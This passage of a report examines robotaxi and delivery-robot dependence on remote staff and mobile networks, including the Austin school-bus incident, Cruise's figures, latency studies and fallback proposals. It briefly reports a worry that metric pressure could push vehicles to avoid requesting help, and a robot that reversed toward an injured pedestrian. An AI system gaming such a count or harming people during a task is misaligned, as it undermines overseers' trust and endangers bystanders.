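Markey's office has a better argument about the connection. Several companies design their vehicles to pull over if the vehicles can't reach remote staff in time, and the office's report treats this as evidence that the vehicles rely on those staff. It could also be a precaution, as Motional says it is. Whatever the reason for the rule, a passenger whose car has pulled over for lack of a signal depends on the network. Smith and the legal scholar Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans, drawn up with help from local officials, that cover lost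 communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubted this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road had no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

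The Waymo car sent its staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past, this time in the lane beside it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and neither car crashed.

Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American driver's license or saw an outdated picture. The first explanation is unlikely because the agent was not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents without American licenses work. The NTSB has not published the latency or said what the agent could see. One guess is that the passing traffic made the scene look normal.

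The car's first response was correct, and the human's answer made things worse. Operators have to explain why a system that can reject bad advice accepted this answer, while critics have to accept that in this case the software would have obeyed the law for longer if it had been left waiting. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus.

The safeguard failed at the red light in San Francisco and the bus in Austin because in both cases the agent supplied a fact about a signal. An obstacle check gives the same result for an empty lane beside a school bus whether or not the bus's lights are flashing, so the companies' assurance is weak for advice about signals.

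A company could make its cars rely less on a single remote agent's advice. It might require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped while its own software still rates the bus's signals as probably active. Either rule would leave more cars waiting behind parked buses and give staff more work. The delays and extra work seem reasonable near children, but less so at every dark traffic light in a blackout.

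Later events have not settled how often this happens. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case in Austin on March 25, 2026. In November, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's earlier software fix for school buses had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November 2025. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

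It is unclear how many of these violations followed an answer from remote staff. In the January case, about two months after the fix, the car did stop. If other cars also stopped correctly and then moved because of wrong advice, better detection of buses would not have been enough. The NTSB's final report may show whether they did. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected such a report to take 12 to 24 months, which points to 2027 or later.

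### Cruise's figures and the dispute over frequency

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff help the vehicles, a figure that would be stronger evidence for the critics than any single incident. His office called this critical information and accused the companies of hiding how autonomous their vehicles really are. It was most concerned about Tesla, because Tesla's remote operators can also drive the car.

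The only large disclosure so far came from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in November 2023. A month earlier, one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle hit her, and Cruise had taken its fleet off the road. The New York Times then reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Cruise confirmed much of this but disputed what it meant. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* collects the company's replies. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that staff assisted the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban areas, which he considered low enough that reducing it further would save little money. A spokesperson said a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles and one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. The spokesperson added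 that the cars often requested help before it was certain they would need it, and that the assistants gave them "wayfinding intel" without controlling them.

These numbers are consistent with one another. At an average of 10 miles per hour, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles. If it receives help for 2 to 4 percent of that time, each session lasts between about 29 and 72 seconds. That is far too little human attention for remote driving, which supports Cruise's description of the job, but help every four to five miles is far too frequent to be called exceptional.

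Given the staffing ratio, remote assistants may have had little spare time. An assistant who covers 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time is busy 30 percent of the time. If the assistant covers 20 cars that each need help 4 percent of the time, that rises to 80 percent, and a further 25 percent increase in demand would leave no spare time. The newspaper's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is consistent with this ratio because it includes all operations staff.

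Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, suggested at the time that remote operators might be the dark secret of the whole industry. Smith and Wansley (2026) write in *Regulating Robotaxis* that remote help is frequent in practice, and give Cruise's rate as their example. That rate is weak evidence for late 2026 because it is three years old and comes from a single company that has since left the business.

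However, Waymo's published staffing figures don't rule out a similar rate. In February, its cars were driving four million miles a week. At one session every 4.5 miles, that would have produced about 890,000 sessions a week. The agents on duty could have handled that many if each session took no more than about 48 seconds and they did nothing else. Waymo's true rate is probably lower, but outsiders can't verify that.

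Koopman, usually the harshest of these critics, expects robotaxis to need human help for the foreseeable future, but he sees a danger in counting how often they request it. If investors and senators judge companies by that count, engineers will come under pressure to lower it, and a car may drive on when it should have requested help. Waymo's cars send people some questions that the cars could resolve alone, which would raise the company's count but may well be the safer design.

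This is a good reason for companies to publish more than one number, such as how often an answer changed what the car did, how long cars stood in traffic while they waited, and how often the answer was wrong. Those figures would help distinguish a cautious car that sends many unnecessary questions from one that can't get through a construction zone alone. The companies probably have much of the data already, since Motional sorts its requests by type and Waymo measures its agents on correctness.

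## The third view: remote driving as a planned part of the service

Operators and critics argue over whether advice from a distant person counts as driving. A few companies avoid the argument because they plan for a person to drive the car remotely at least some of the time. They accept that this makes them depend on the network, and they try to limit the consequences when it fails. Vay, which has offices in Berlin and Las Vegas, uses remote driving on every trip, while Tesla keeps it for stuck cars that can't be freed any other way.

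### Vay's empty cars

Vay rents out electric cars in Las Vegas. A customer orders one in an app, and a remote driver drives the empty car to the pickup point. The customer gets in and drives it like any other rental car. When the customer gets out, a remote driver takes over again, so the customer doesn't have to look for parking. Vay (2026) puts the average wait at under 10 minutes and the price at about half that of ride-hailing.

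At the end of April 2026, Vay had 175 cars on the road, up from about 100 four months earlier, and had passed 60,000 rides. That summer, its newsletter *In this edition* reported more than 100,000 customer trips. Vay has also announced a service with partners near the port of Antwerp-Bruges (*Industry latest Europe's first commercial remote driving launch*). In Germany, a rule permitting remote driving took effect in December 2025, according to *Germany*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird.

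Vay's remote driver sits at a station with a steering wheel and pedals, watches several live camera views and hears the street, including sirens. Vay does not describe this work as advice. If the link fails, an empty Vay car no longer has a driver.

Each car needs a remote driver's full attention, but only while it is empty. Suppose a remote driver spends ten minutes delivering a car, the customer drives it for 45 minutes, and the remote driver spends five minutes taking it away. The car takes up a quarter of the remote driver's hour, so one driver could serve four cars if customers don't all order at once. That is far fewer cars per person than Waymo has, but Vay doesn't need software that can drive across a city.

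The arrangement also means that no customer is on board if the link fails during remote driving, though other people on the street are still at risk. Vay says on its safety page that a network problem triggers "a safe, controlled stop automatically", and its drivers practice such maneuvers on private ground.

Vay's *Our teledriving first approach* (2024) describes two safety controllers, one in the car and one at the station, that manage the commands passing between them. Vay developed the controllers' components to as high as ASIL D, the strictest grade in the car industry's standard for electronic failures. The grade concerns how dependably a controller does what its designers intended, and is little help in judging whether the car should stop in a particular lane with a truck behind it.

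### Tesla's 10 mph limit

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have an automated driving system, so remote driving is a rescue tool there. In its letter to Markey, Tesla calls it the "final escalation maneuver", for use after every other intervention has failed. Before that point, an operator can change the destination, reboot a system or move the car a short distance forward or back at low speed.

An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car's speed is then limited to 10 mph and its acceleration is also limited. According to the letter, direct control must also begin from a standstill, which is stricter than the 2 mph limit. Before the car accepts any command, the system checks connection quality and vehicle health, and the automated driving system has to grant access.

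These conditions suit a car that is in working order but has met a situation it can't handle. If the car's systems are faulty, the health check may block the operator from driving it, and someone has to fetch it. The connection check likewise blocks remote driving over a poor connection. Both restrictions are sensible because the car is already stopped, and a bad remote maneuver could make things worse.

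Tesla says it has the tool so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee. At 10 mph, a car covers 30 meters in under seven seconds, which is enough to clear most intersections.

### From the camera to the wheels

Remote driving works as a loop that starts with a camera on the car. The camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second, so it may not capture an event that happens just after one picture until the next, 33 milliseconds later. An encoder compresses the video, mostly by keeping only what has changed since the previous picture. The modem sends the result over the uplink, the part of the mobile connection that carries data away from the vehicle. At the station, a computer decodes the video and displays it.

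The remote driver sees a brake light come on, decides what to do and presses a pedal. A command of a few numbers travels back to the car, where a computer applies the brakes. A driver in the car also needs time to react, but the remote driver has the loop's full delay on top of that.

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median delay of 516 milliseconds for the whole loop on a commercial 4G network, excluding human reaction time. The table compares that delay with one of 300 milliseconds. The last column adds one second for the driver to react.

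| Speed | Distance in 300 ms | Distance in 516 ms | Distance in 516 ms plus a one-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.3 m | 6.8 m |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 5.8 m | 16.9 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 15.0 m | 44.1 m |

These distances don't include braking. A car that brakes firmly, at 3.4 meters per second squared, needs about 3 more meters to stop from 10 mph and about 18 more from 25 mph.

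Delay also makes steering harder. The remote driver corrects a drift that happened half a second ago, and the car drifts further before the correction arrives. The driver then tends to overcorrect and has to steer back. At walking pace the error stays small, which is one reason remote driving is easier with Tesla's speed cap, or with a sidewalk robot, than on a freeway.

### What the networks deliver

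The 516 milliseconds consist of two parts. The video took a median of 202 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen, and the car took a median of 318 to respond to the controls. (Medians need not add up exactly.) In an earlier test, the car's response alone took close to 800 milliseconds, so the equipment is improving.

Moving from 4G to 5G reduced the total delay only to 498 milliseconds. The 5G service was "non-standalone", which means it paired 5G radio with the older 4G core network. A full 5G network might do better, but the radio and the core account for only part of the delay.

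In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues tested a Kia Soul over 5G and also found an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen. A message took 47 milliseconds to travel over the network and back. If the one-way trip took half of that, the network accounted for about 24 milliseconds of the video delay, and the camera, encoder, decoder and screen accounted for nearly 180. A company that wants a shorter average delay should therefore start with its video equipment.

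Distance adds even less delay. Vay's *In this edition a year of progress innovation and momentum* (2025) describes a demonstration in the San Francisco Bay Area with no safety driver in the car and the remote driver in Las Vegas, roughly 670 kilometers away. That distance adds only three or four milliseconds each way.

The telecom and car industry's targets are much tighter than these results. According to *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), the industry association 5GAA allows 100 milliseconds for sensor data to reach the station and 20 milliseconds for a command to reach the car. The measured video delay was twice the 100-millisecond target. The 318-millisecond control delay is harder to compare with the 20-millisecond target because it includes the time the car's machinery takes to move.

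Commands need only about 0.3 megabits per second. *Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, by DriveU.auto, which sells connectivity for remote driving, puts good compressed video at 4 to 10 megabits per second. If each of four cameras needs that much, the car must send 16 to 40 megabits per second continuously. Mobile networks give most of their capacity to downloads because phone users mainly watch video, whereas a remotely driven car mainly sends it. When upload capacity drops, the encoder has to reduce the picture quality or fall behind. If it reduces the quality, a child at the far end of the street may appear as only a few blurred blocks.

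The 4G and 5G tests that produced the 516 and 498 millisecond delays took place in a parking lot with the car standing still. A moving car passes from one tower to the next, and the delay can jump at each handover. Coverage gaps and congestion add to the problem.

Average performance figures don't show how long a connection's worst outages last. Suppose a link works 99.9 percent of the time, which leaves 3.6 seconds of outage in an hour of driving. Those seconds would be a nuisance if they were spread over 36 gaps of a tenth of a second, but in a single gap, a car at 25 mph would travel 40 meters without a driver. Anyone judging a remote-driving service should want to see the length of its worst gaps before its median latency.

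### Braking when the link drops

A remotely driven car without an automated driving system can't continue when the link fails, because nobody is watching the road. The obvious response is to brake at once. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines how that affects the car behind.

The researchers took their following distances from real traffic. A drone had filmed cars on a straight city street with a speed limit of 50 km/h (31 mph), and they picked out pairs in which one car was clearly following another. They discarded pairs with a cyclist or pedestrian between or beside the cars. They used each remaining video frame, about 186,000 in all, as the starting point of a simulation in which the front car lost its link and braked in a straight line.

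The driver behind reacted after a delay of between zero and 2.5 seconds. The researchers modeled that driver in two ways. In one model, the driver braked at a constant 3.41 meters per second squared. In the other, the driver adjusted the braking to the gap and the speed difference, and so often braked more gently. The table shows the share of starting points that ended in a collision, with each range running from one model's result to the other's.

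| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Reaction time matters so much because it determines how large a gap a car needs behind the one ahead. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop. But the rear car first continues at full speed while its driver reacts, so the gap has to be at least as long as the distance it covers in that time. At 50 km/h, a two-second reaction requires a gap of 28 meters, much more than many city drivers leave.

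If the front car brakes half as hard and the driver behind brakes fully, the required gap falls from 28 meters to about 7. But the front car then needs 57 meters to stop instead of 28, and it rolls for about eight seconds with nobody in charge, during which it may leave its lane or hit something ahead. The simulation didn't include these risks because it counted only collisions from behind.

Brettin and colleagues stress that their percentages are not crash rates. They didn't estimate how often links fail or how often somebody follows closely. Consecutive frames of one pair show nearly the same scene, and all the data come from one stretch of road. The longer reaction times may also overstate the danger. Road engineers use values like 2.5 seconds to allow for slow drivers, so an alert driver may be closer to the 8 or 9 percent in the first row. Automatic emergency braking, which the simulation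 left out, would prevent or soften some of the collisions.

Surprise, however, raises the risk of a collision when a remotely driven car brakes because it has lost its data connection. Drivers who see a red light or a child near the curb expect the car ahead to brake. They can't see a lost connection, so the brake lights are their first warning. The resulting collisions would add to those that already happen in city traffic.

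If the front car is empty, a rear-end crash can't injure a customer inside it, but it could still injure people in the car behind, or pedestrians if the impact pushes the front car onto the sidewalk. A heavy truck behind would make the damage worse. The paper's case against an automatic emergency stop seems sound as a warning to designers, but measuring the danger would require records from a real service.

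Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had earlier proposed a "free corridor", which Brettin and colleagues discuss as an alternative. The remote driver's screen shows the path along which the car would brake if the link failed at that moment, and the driver has to keep it clear. A long corridor forces the driver to go slowly, while a short one brings back hard braking. Neither protects a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van after the link has failed.

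### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

That problem led to the 2026 proposal by Brettin and colleagues, which starts with the example of a construction site. The site is outside the automated driving system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to handle, so the car calls a remote driver to steer it between the cones. If the link fails halfway through, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and no part of the system is fit to choose a stopping place.

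The same difficulty undermines the common claim that remote driving extends the area in which a driverless car can work. A remote driver is unnecessary at a construction site the automated driving system can handle, and the system is a poor backup for the remote driver at a site it can't handle.

The paper proposes a separate operational design domain for remote operation. A person may drive or guide the vehicle remotely only in conditions where the vehicle can still complete a minimal risk maneuver without a network connection. A dedicated onboard system would perform this maneuver. It would have to perceive the surroundings and choose a path, because braking blindly doesn't meet the paper's definition of a minimal risk maneuver.

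In the paper's example, the automated driving system can handle a highway only in dry weather, but the dedicated system can also stop the car properly in rain. A remote driver may therefore take over when it starts to rain. Neither system can cope with snow, so when snow is likely the car may have to stay off that road, however good the mobile signal is. The paper allows exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

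Under this rule, a lost connection is a service-quality problem, and the proof of safety depends on equipment inside the car rather than on the network. A 2023 British Standards Institution guide, which the paper cites, similarly calls for enough self-driving ability on board to carry out the maneuver. It also cautions that stopping in a straight line may not be low-risk in many situations.

The rule is demanding, though. The paper concedes that a system able to do all this is a Level 4 system, since no driver remains to take over. Many companies turned to remote driving precisely to avoid building one. One of the paper's four authors works at Vay, which a strict version of the rule would bind.

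The cost of a fallback system depends on how much easier it is to stop well than to drive on. The system only has to find a tolerable place to stop within the next few dozen meters, not understand a worker's hand signals or find a way out of the construction site. But as the authors acknowledge, conditions that make the main system fail, such as heavy rain on the sensors, may make the fallback fail too.

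The proposal also covers remote assistance. A robotaxi operator could reply that its automated driving system stays in control of the vehicle while a person advises it, so it always has a maneuver available. That answer is fair if the system can stop properly in the situation where it needs advice. The proposed rule would require the company to demonstrate this for construction sites as well as ordinary streets.

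### A quick rescue that needs a good link

Remote driving is probably the best option for a single stuck car with a strong signal. Without it, a car that rejects every suggestion has to wait for a roadside team, which may need to get through the jam the car is causing. A remote driver could start within seconds of the connection check.

However, remote driving needs a good connection, and cars get stuck at large events and in blackouts, when mobile networks are also under strain. A remote driver needs a continuous, nearly current view from several cameras, while a remote assistant can answer a yes-or-no question from one sharp picture that is several seconds old. So as a link gets worse, remote driving should become unusable well before remote assistance does.

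Remote driving also takes more labor. If 100 cars each need five minutes of remote driving and ten operators are available, freeing them all takes 50 minutes, assuming no connection drops. A company that can drive its cars remotely still needs roadside crews and cars that choose better places to stop.

Tesla's limits on remote driving make the trade-off reasonable for rescues. If the link drops at 10 mph, the car can stop within about 3 meters. A car that hits it from behind is probably moving slowly too, though even that can cause injuries. Vay depends more on its fallback because its remote drivers take cars across a city in ordinary traffic. After more than 100,000 trips, it should have records of how often its cars lost their link, how hard they braked and how close the next vehicle was.

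## Delivery robots and their remote supervisors

Many sidewalk delivery robots travel at about walking pace. At that speed, a robot moves less than a meter during a half-second delay, so a person can steer it over an ordinary mobile connection. Some companies started with remote steering and added autonomy later, while others built robots that do most of the driving themselves. Both kinds have remote supervisors. Their makers can rely on supervisors more than a robotaxi company could, because a small robot that loses contact with its supervisor can usually stop.

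Stopping is acceptable for a delivery robot because it is slow and light. A loaded robot that weighs 100 kilograms and travels at 3 mph can stop in about a quarter of a meter, and it has less than a thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 25 mph. The robot carries no passenger, and the people behind it are mostly on foot. A passer-by may be able to move it. Warehouse Automation's *Who Comes to the Rescue of Stranded Robots* describes a student in Berkeley, California, who found a robot stuck in mud after it had backed away from a flight of stairs. She lifted it onto the sidewalk and it drove away.

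Stopping works well for a delivery robot on a wide, quiet sidewalk, but much less well on a curb ramp, road crossing or railroad track.

### Serve's supervisors and its accounts

Serve Robotics, a spin-off from Uber, delivers orders from Uber Eats and DoorDash in several US cities. Because its shares trade publicly, it has to tell investors how the business could fail. Its annual report for 2025, the *Form 10-K*, describes its dependence on human help and mobile networks more openly than most company websites do.

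The robots leave a depot in the morning, receive orders through the delivery platforms and return at night. Remote supervisors monitor them by mobile connection and video, and help when a robot has to cross an intersection or its way is blocked. If a robot breaks down or doesn't have enough charge to return, a nearby team member repairs or collects it.

Serve says it still uses people because a machine that is safe with no human help takes far more time and money to build than one that can request occasional support, especially for "high consequence safety-critical decisions". The robotaxi industry's best practice treats remote assistance as not safety-critical, but Serve wants a person available for safety-critical decisions, which presumably include crossing a road.

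Serve's supervisors also seem to do more than advise. The company calls some of their work "remote piloting", and says a robot will override a supervisor's command and stop if the command puts it at risk of a collision. Like Waymo's check, this protects less well against a supervisor misreading a traffic signal than against an obstacle, though Serve's software also recognizes traffic signals and could in principle catch the mistake.

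Serve Robotics classes its robots as Level 4, meaning that they can drive "for periods of time" without a person overseeing their movement. SAE's definition is stricter because it also requires the system to perform the fallback without human help. Serve mainly emphasizes the economic benefit that one supervisor can oversee several deliveries when the robots don't need constant watching.

The company's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many robots each supervisor oversees. Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 robots a day made deliveries from April to June, including the hospital robots it acquired in January. That is well under half of the more than 2,000 it has deployed, so a ratio based on the whole fleet would overstate the number of robots per supervisor. The active robots were available for a combined 9,809 hours a day, or about 893,000 hours over the quarter.

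One supervisor per robot, at $20 an hour, would have cost $17.9 million. Serve spent $19.9 million that quarter on its cost of revenue and operations combined, which also included repairs, depots and the other expenses of running the robots. One-to-one supervision at American wages is therefore very unlikely. But outside vendors provide some of the remote piloting, partly from centers abroad. At $5 an hour, one supervisor per robot would have cost $4.5 million, which the budget could have covered. The accounts are consistent with Serve's claim but are not enough to confirm it.

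Serve Robotics says in its annual report that its robots rely on broadband to operate, and that power cuts or lost connectivity would hurt the service. The company adds that its piloting vendors could suffer power failures, internet congestion or increased latency, and that losing access to a necessary third-party component could stop the entire fleet from operating.

Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is good evidence of dependence but not of how often anything fails. Serve says vendor disruptions have had no material impact so far, but "material" in a financial filing means important to investors, and an hour's stall in one city might not qualify.

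### Starship's missing one percent

Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia, has a larger fleet and makes a stronger claim of independence. Its *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 robots operate at about 300 locations in eight countries, and that they have made 10 million deliveries, traveled 22 million kilometers and crossed roughly 200 million roads. Those totals average about 2.2 kilometers and 20 crossings per delivery, or one crossing every 110 meters.

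Starship Technologies' delivery robots make more than 125,000 crossings a day at Level 4 "without active human supervision", according to Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*. Starship's own *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* instead describes them as "99% autonomous".

The remaining 1 percent could be a share of distance or of crossings. If it is a share of distance, it comes to 22 meters of an average delivery, enough for a person to guide the robot across one wide road on every trip. If it is a share of crossings, people step in about 1,250 times a day across the fleet, or once in every five deliveries. A lost link could interrupt any trip in the first case but would go unnoticed on most trips in the second.

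A company could report a high number of robots per supervisor even if a person had to approve every street crossing. If each of the 125,000 daily crossings took 20 seconds to approve, the work would add up to 694 hours a day. With robots running 12 hours a day and requests arriving evenly, 58 people on duty could handle it, or one for every 52 robots, though mealtime peaks would require more staff.

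Starship told the trade publication Fierce Sensors (*Freshman trauma*) that its staff can also take control of a robot over a wireless connection if a serious accident is developing. This seems a weak safeguard for a robot that nobody is actively supervising. By Koopman's estimate, someone who has just joined may need 45 seconds to understand the scene, and a robot at walking pace crosses a four-lane street in about 11 seconds, so the onboard software has to prevent the accident.

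Small, slow delivery robots can still injure people. 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize* describes a police report from Arizona State University, where a Starship robot abruptly changed direction and knocked over an employee, injuring her. It began to drive away, then reversed toward her while she was still on the ground. The robot should have stopped after the first contact, so this case supports a low threshold for stopping.

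Much of Starship's record comes from university campuses, which have many footpaths and slow traffic. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that the company had grown to 67 US campuses before it announced in May that it was shifting its focus elsewhere. Other makers took over some of those campuses in the fall. The Observer's *Notre Dame food delivery robots join mass exodus from college campuses* (2026) quotes chief executive Ahti Heinla on the new priorities, which are grocery chains and hot food in European and American cities. Jalopnik's *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* reports that 1,200 robots, or about 40 percent of the fleet, will move to cities. Starship already works in cities, but these robots will meet busier roads and more crowded sidewalks than they did on campus, and may need more help.

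### Robots that began with a pilot

Kiwibot began at the other extreme, with frequent human intervention. *Robots roam some campuses and city streets as contactless food delivery grows* (Fortune, 2021) gives the company's own count of 400 robots on campuses and in downtown Miami. Kiwibot had offices in Los Angeles and Medellín, Colombia, and the robotics website GReverse reports that workers in Medellín intervened every 5 to 10 seconds. GReverse is not a strong source, but that rate would fit a plausible design halfway between remote driving and full autonomy, in which a person sets the next short stretch of the route and the robot follows it.

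Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company and one of the larger operators, relied on remote drivers and is now trying to do without them. In February, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its Coco 2 robot as the shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Sacra's *Coco*, a business analysis, puts the company's fleet at about 1,000 robots, and Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries* reports a target of thousands by the end of 2026. Sacra's analysis also says that one person covers several robots, but Robotics Press' *Coco Robotics* notes that the company has not disclosed the ratio. It is also unclear from the February launch how many of the older robots still need a driver.

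Coco has a financial reason to make its robots more autonomous. According to Sacra, a delivery already earns more than it costs, including the remote operator's pay, and more autonomy mainly widens that margin. Reduced dependence on the network is a side effect.

How a lost connection affects these robots depends mostly on how often a person has to make a decision. The table assumes a walking pace of 1.4 meters per second and a road crossing every 110 meters, as in Starship's figures.

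| The person's role | How far the robot can go after losing the link |
|---|---|
| Steers continuously | Its braking distance, well under 1 m |
| Gives an instruction every 5 to 10 seconds | Up to 7–14 m |
| Approves each road crossing | Up to about 110 m |
| Helps only when the robot is stuck | Possibly the rest of the trip |

The last case is the only one in which a company could truthfully say that its robots don't need the network to drive. A robot that needs approval at each crossing may drive itself for more than 80 percent of the distance, but if it loses its connection, it has to stop at the next crossing.

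### Losing the link on a sidewalk or in a crossing

Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them completely if the power, the electronics or the onboard computer fails. A lost network connection is not among these failures and calls for a different response, because the sensors and motors still work.

A delivery robot that has to stop on a sidewalk should usually move aside first. A robot 2 feet wide that stops in the middle of a 5-foot sidewalk leaves 18 inches on each side. At the edge, it leaves 36 inches, the minimum width that US accessibility standards set for a wheelchair route. A robot that depends on continuous remote steering can't move aside on its own unless it also has software that finds the edge and checks that it is clear. Brettin and colleagues distinguish between a minimal risk maneuver and just stopping, and that distinction also applies to robots traveling at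 3 mph.

Once a robot has started crossing a street, it should normally keep going. If it stops halfway across four lanes, it stands in traffic, where the driver of a tall vehicle might not see it because it is so low. This is one reason many of these robots carry flags. Finishing the crossing from that point takes only about five more seconds. A supervisor's approval should therefore cover the whole crossing, and the robot should not set off unless it could reach the far curb without further help. Serve's robots cross only at controlled intersections during a walk signal, so the time available is known. A robot that has a remote driver and no fallback software cannot finish a crossing without the driver's help.

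A robot waiting for a person's approval to cross can also obstruct wheelchair users, because it needs the same curb ramps and often stops on or near them. In 2019, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh reported that a Starship robot standing on a curb ramp had blocked her way out of the street. The university paused the robots, and Fortune reported that deliveries resumed once Starship had addressed the issue. It is unclear whether the robot was waiting for a person's approval, a traffic signal or something else.

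A robot's low weight does little to protect someone who can't step around it or lift it. A robot that waits on a curb ramp for ten seconds can be more dangerous than one that waits against a wall for ten minutes. Companies could reduce the danger by having robots wait a few meters back from the ramp and approach only once they have permission and the signal is about to change. This would add some time at each of the 20 crossings on an average Starship delivery.

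Permits give cities some leverage over such details. Serve Robotics writes that most US sidewalks are open to delivery robots by default, and that more than 25 states and a number of cities expressly permit them. It also tells investors that some jurisdictions have banned or restricted robots after incidents involving people with disabilities, and that regulators could revoke or refuse to renew its permits. A city could reasonably use permit conditions to specify where robots wait, require that they can clear a crossing if they lose their connection, and set a deadline for crews to remove stopped robots.

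### Fifteen minutes on the tracks

On Thursday, January 15, 2026, a Coco robot stopped on railroad tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes before a Brightline passenger train hit and destroyed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440*. Nobody was hurt. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, and reports that the crash briefly stopped traffic on the line.

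In a statement to Fox Business' *SEE IT*, Coco vice president Carl Hansen blamed "a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks" rather than the network, and said that the robot was not on a delivery. *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, notes that human safety pilots monitor these robots. Even with a perfect connection, a remote pilot can't drive a robot whose hardware has failed.

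Coco also had some warning. A witness quoted in Futurism's *On the Rails* said that a nearby Uber Eats courier had contacted the company to report the robot's location. It is unclear from public accounts how early that call came, but a quarter of an hour is long enough to warn a railroad if somebody at the company knows where the robot is and whom to call. The most useful thing the remote staff could have done was call the railroad, and US railroad crossings have signs with an emergency phone number for this purpose.

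A small robot's usual advantages did not help on the railway track in Miami. Passers-by can drag a light robot off a sidewalk, but they should not walk onto an active track to do it. A brake that locks when the electronics fail is sensible almost anywhere else, but on a track it would hold the robot between the rails. The simplest precaution is to route robots around tracks, even if the trip takes longer.

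Two weeks later, Patronis (2026), a Republican congressman from Florida, wrote to the NTSB asking for information about the collision. He attributed the lack of injuries to the robot's small size relative to the train and warned that a future collision could be far more severe. The warning seems right for larger vehicles. A sidewalk robot is unlikely to do much damage to a passenger train, though hard braking can still injure people on board.

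The incidents involving mud in Berkeley, a fall in Arizona, a curb ramp in Pittsburgh and a train in Miami each involved one robot, unlike the fleet stall in Wuhan, and none is known to have been caused by a network failure. Sidewalk robots may still lose their connections often. One that waits ten minutes for a signal won't make the news, and even 50 stalled across a city would attract less attention than five robotaxis stopped in an intersection.

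### Bike lanes and delivery vans

The argument from low speed is getting weaker as the robots get faster. Serve's current model can reach 11 mph. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes where the law allows it. A robot has more than ten times as much kinetic energy at 13 mph as at 4 mph.

A robot in a bike lane also has cyclists behind it. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers 10 meters during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. If the robot brakes hard because its link has dropped, the cyclist may hit it or swerve into the path of a car. The robot therefore needs a better fallback than it would on a sidewalk. It should slow gradually and leave the lane, which requires onboard perception and planning. A remote driver alone would be a poor safeguard there, so it makes sense for Coco to move to full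 autonomy as it moves into the street.

Two Chinese companies, Neolix and Zelos, build driverless delivery vans with no cab that carry parcels on public roads. A 1,500-kilogram van at 25 mph has roughly a thousand times the kinetic energy of a 100-kilogram sidewalk robot at 3 mph, and a passer-by can't lift it out of the way. It has no passengers to strand, and its parcels can usually wait. But if it stops in a lane, it blocks traffic just as an empty robotaxi would, so it also needs to be able to find a proper stopping place without the link. This is easier for a van that repeats the same run between a depot and a pickup station, because the company can choose stopping places along the route in advance.

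## What vehicles do when the connection or the fleet server fails

A robotaxi that loses its connection still has working sensors, brakes and steering. Several companies say their cars will use these to get out of traffic before stopping. But when fleets stalled in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023 and in Wuhan in 2026, many cars stopped in the middle of the road.

### How a vehicle detects a lost link

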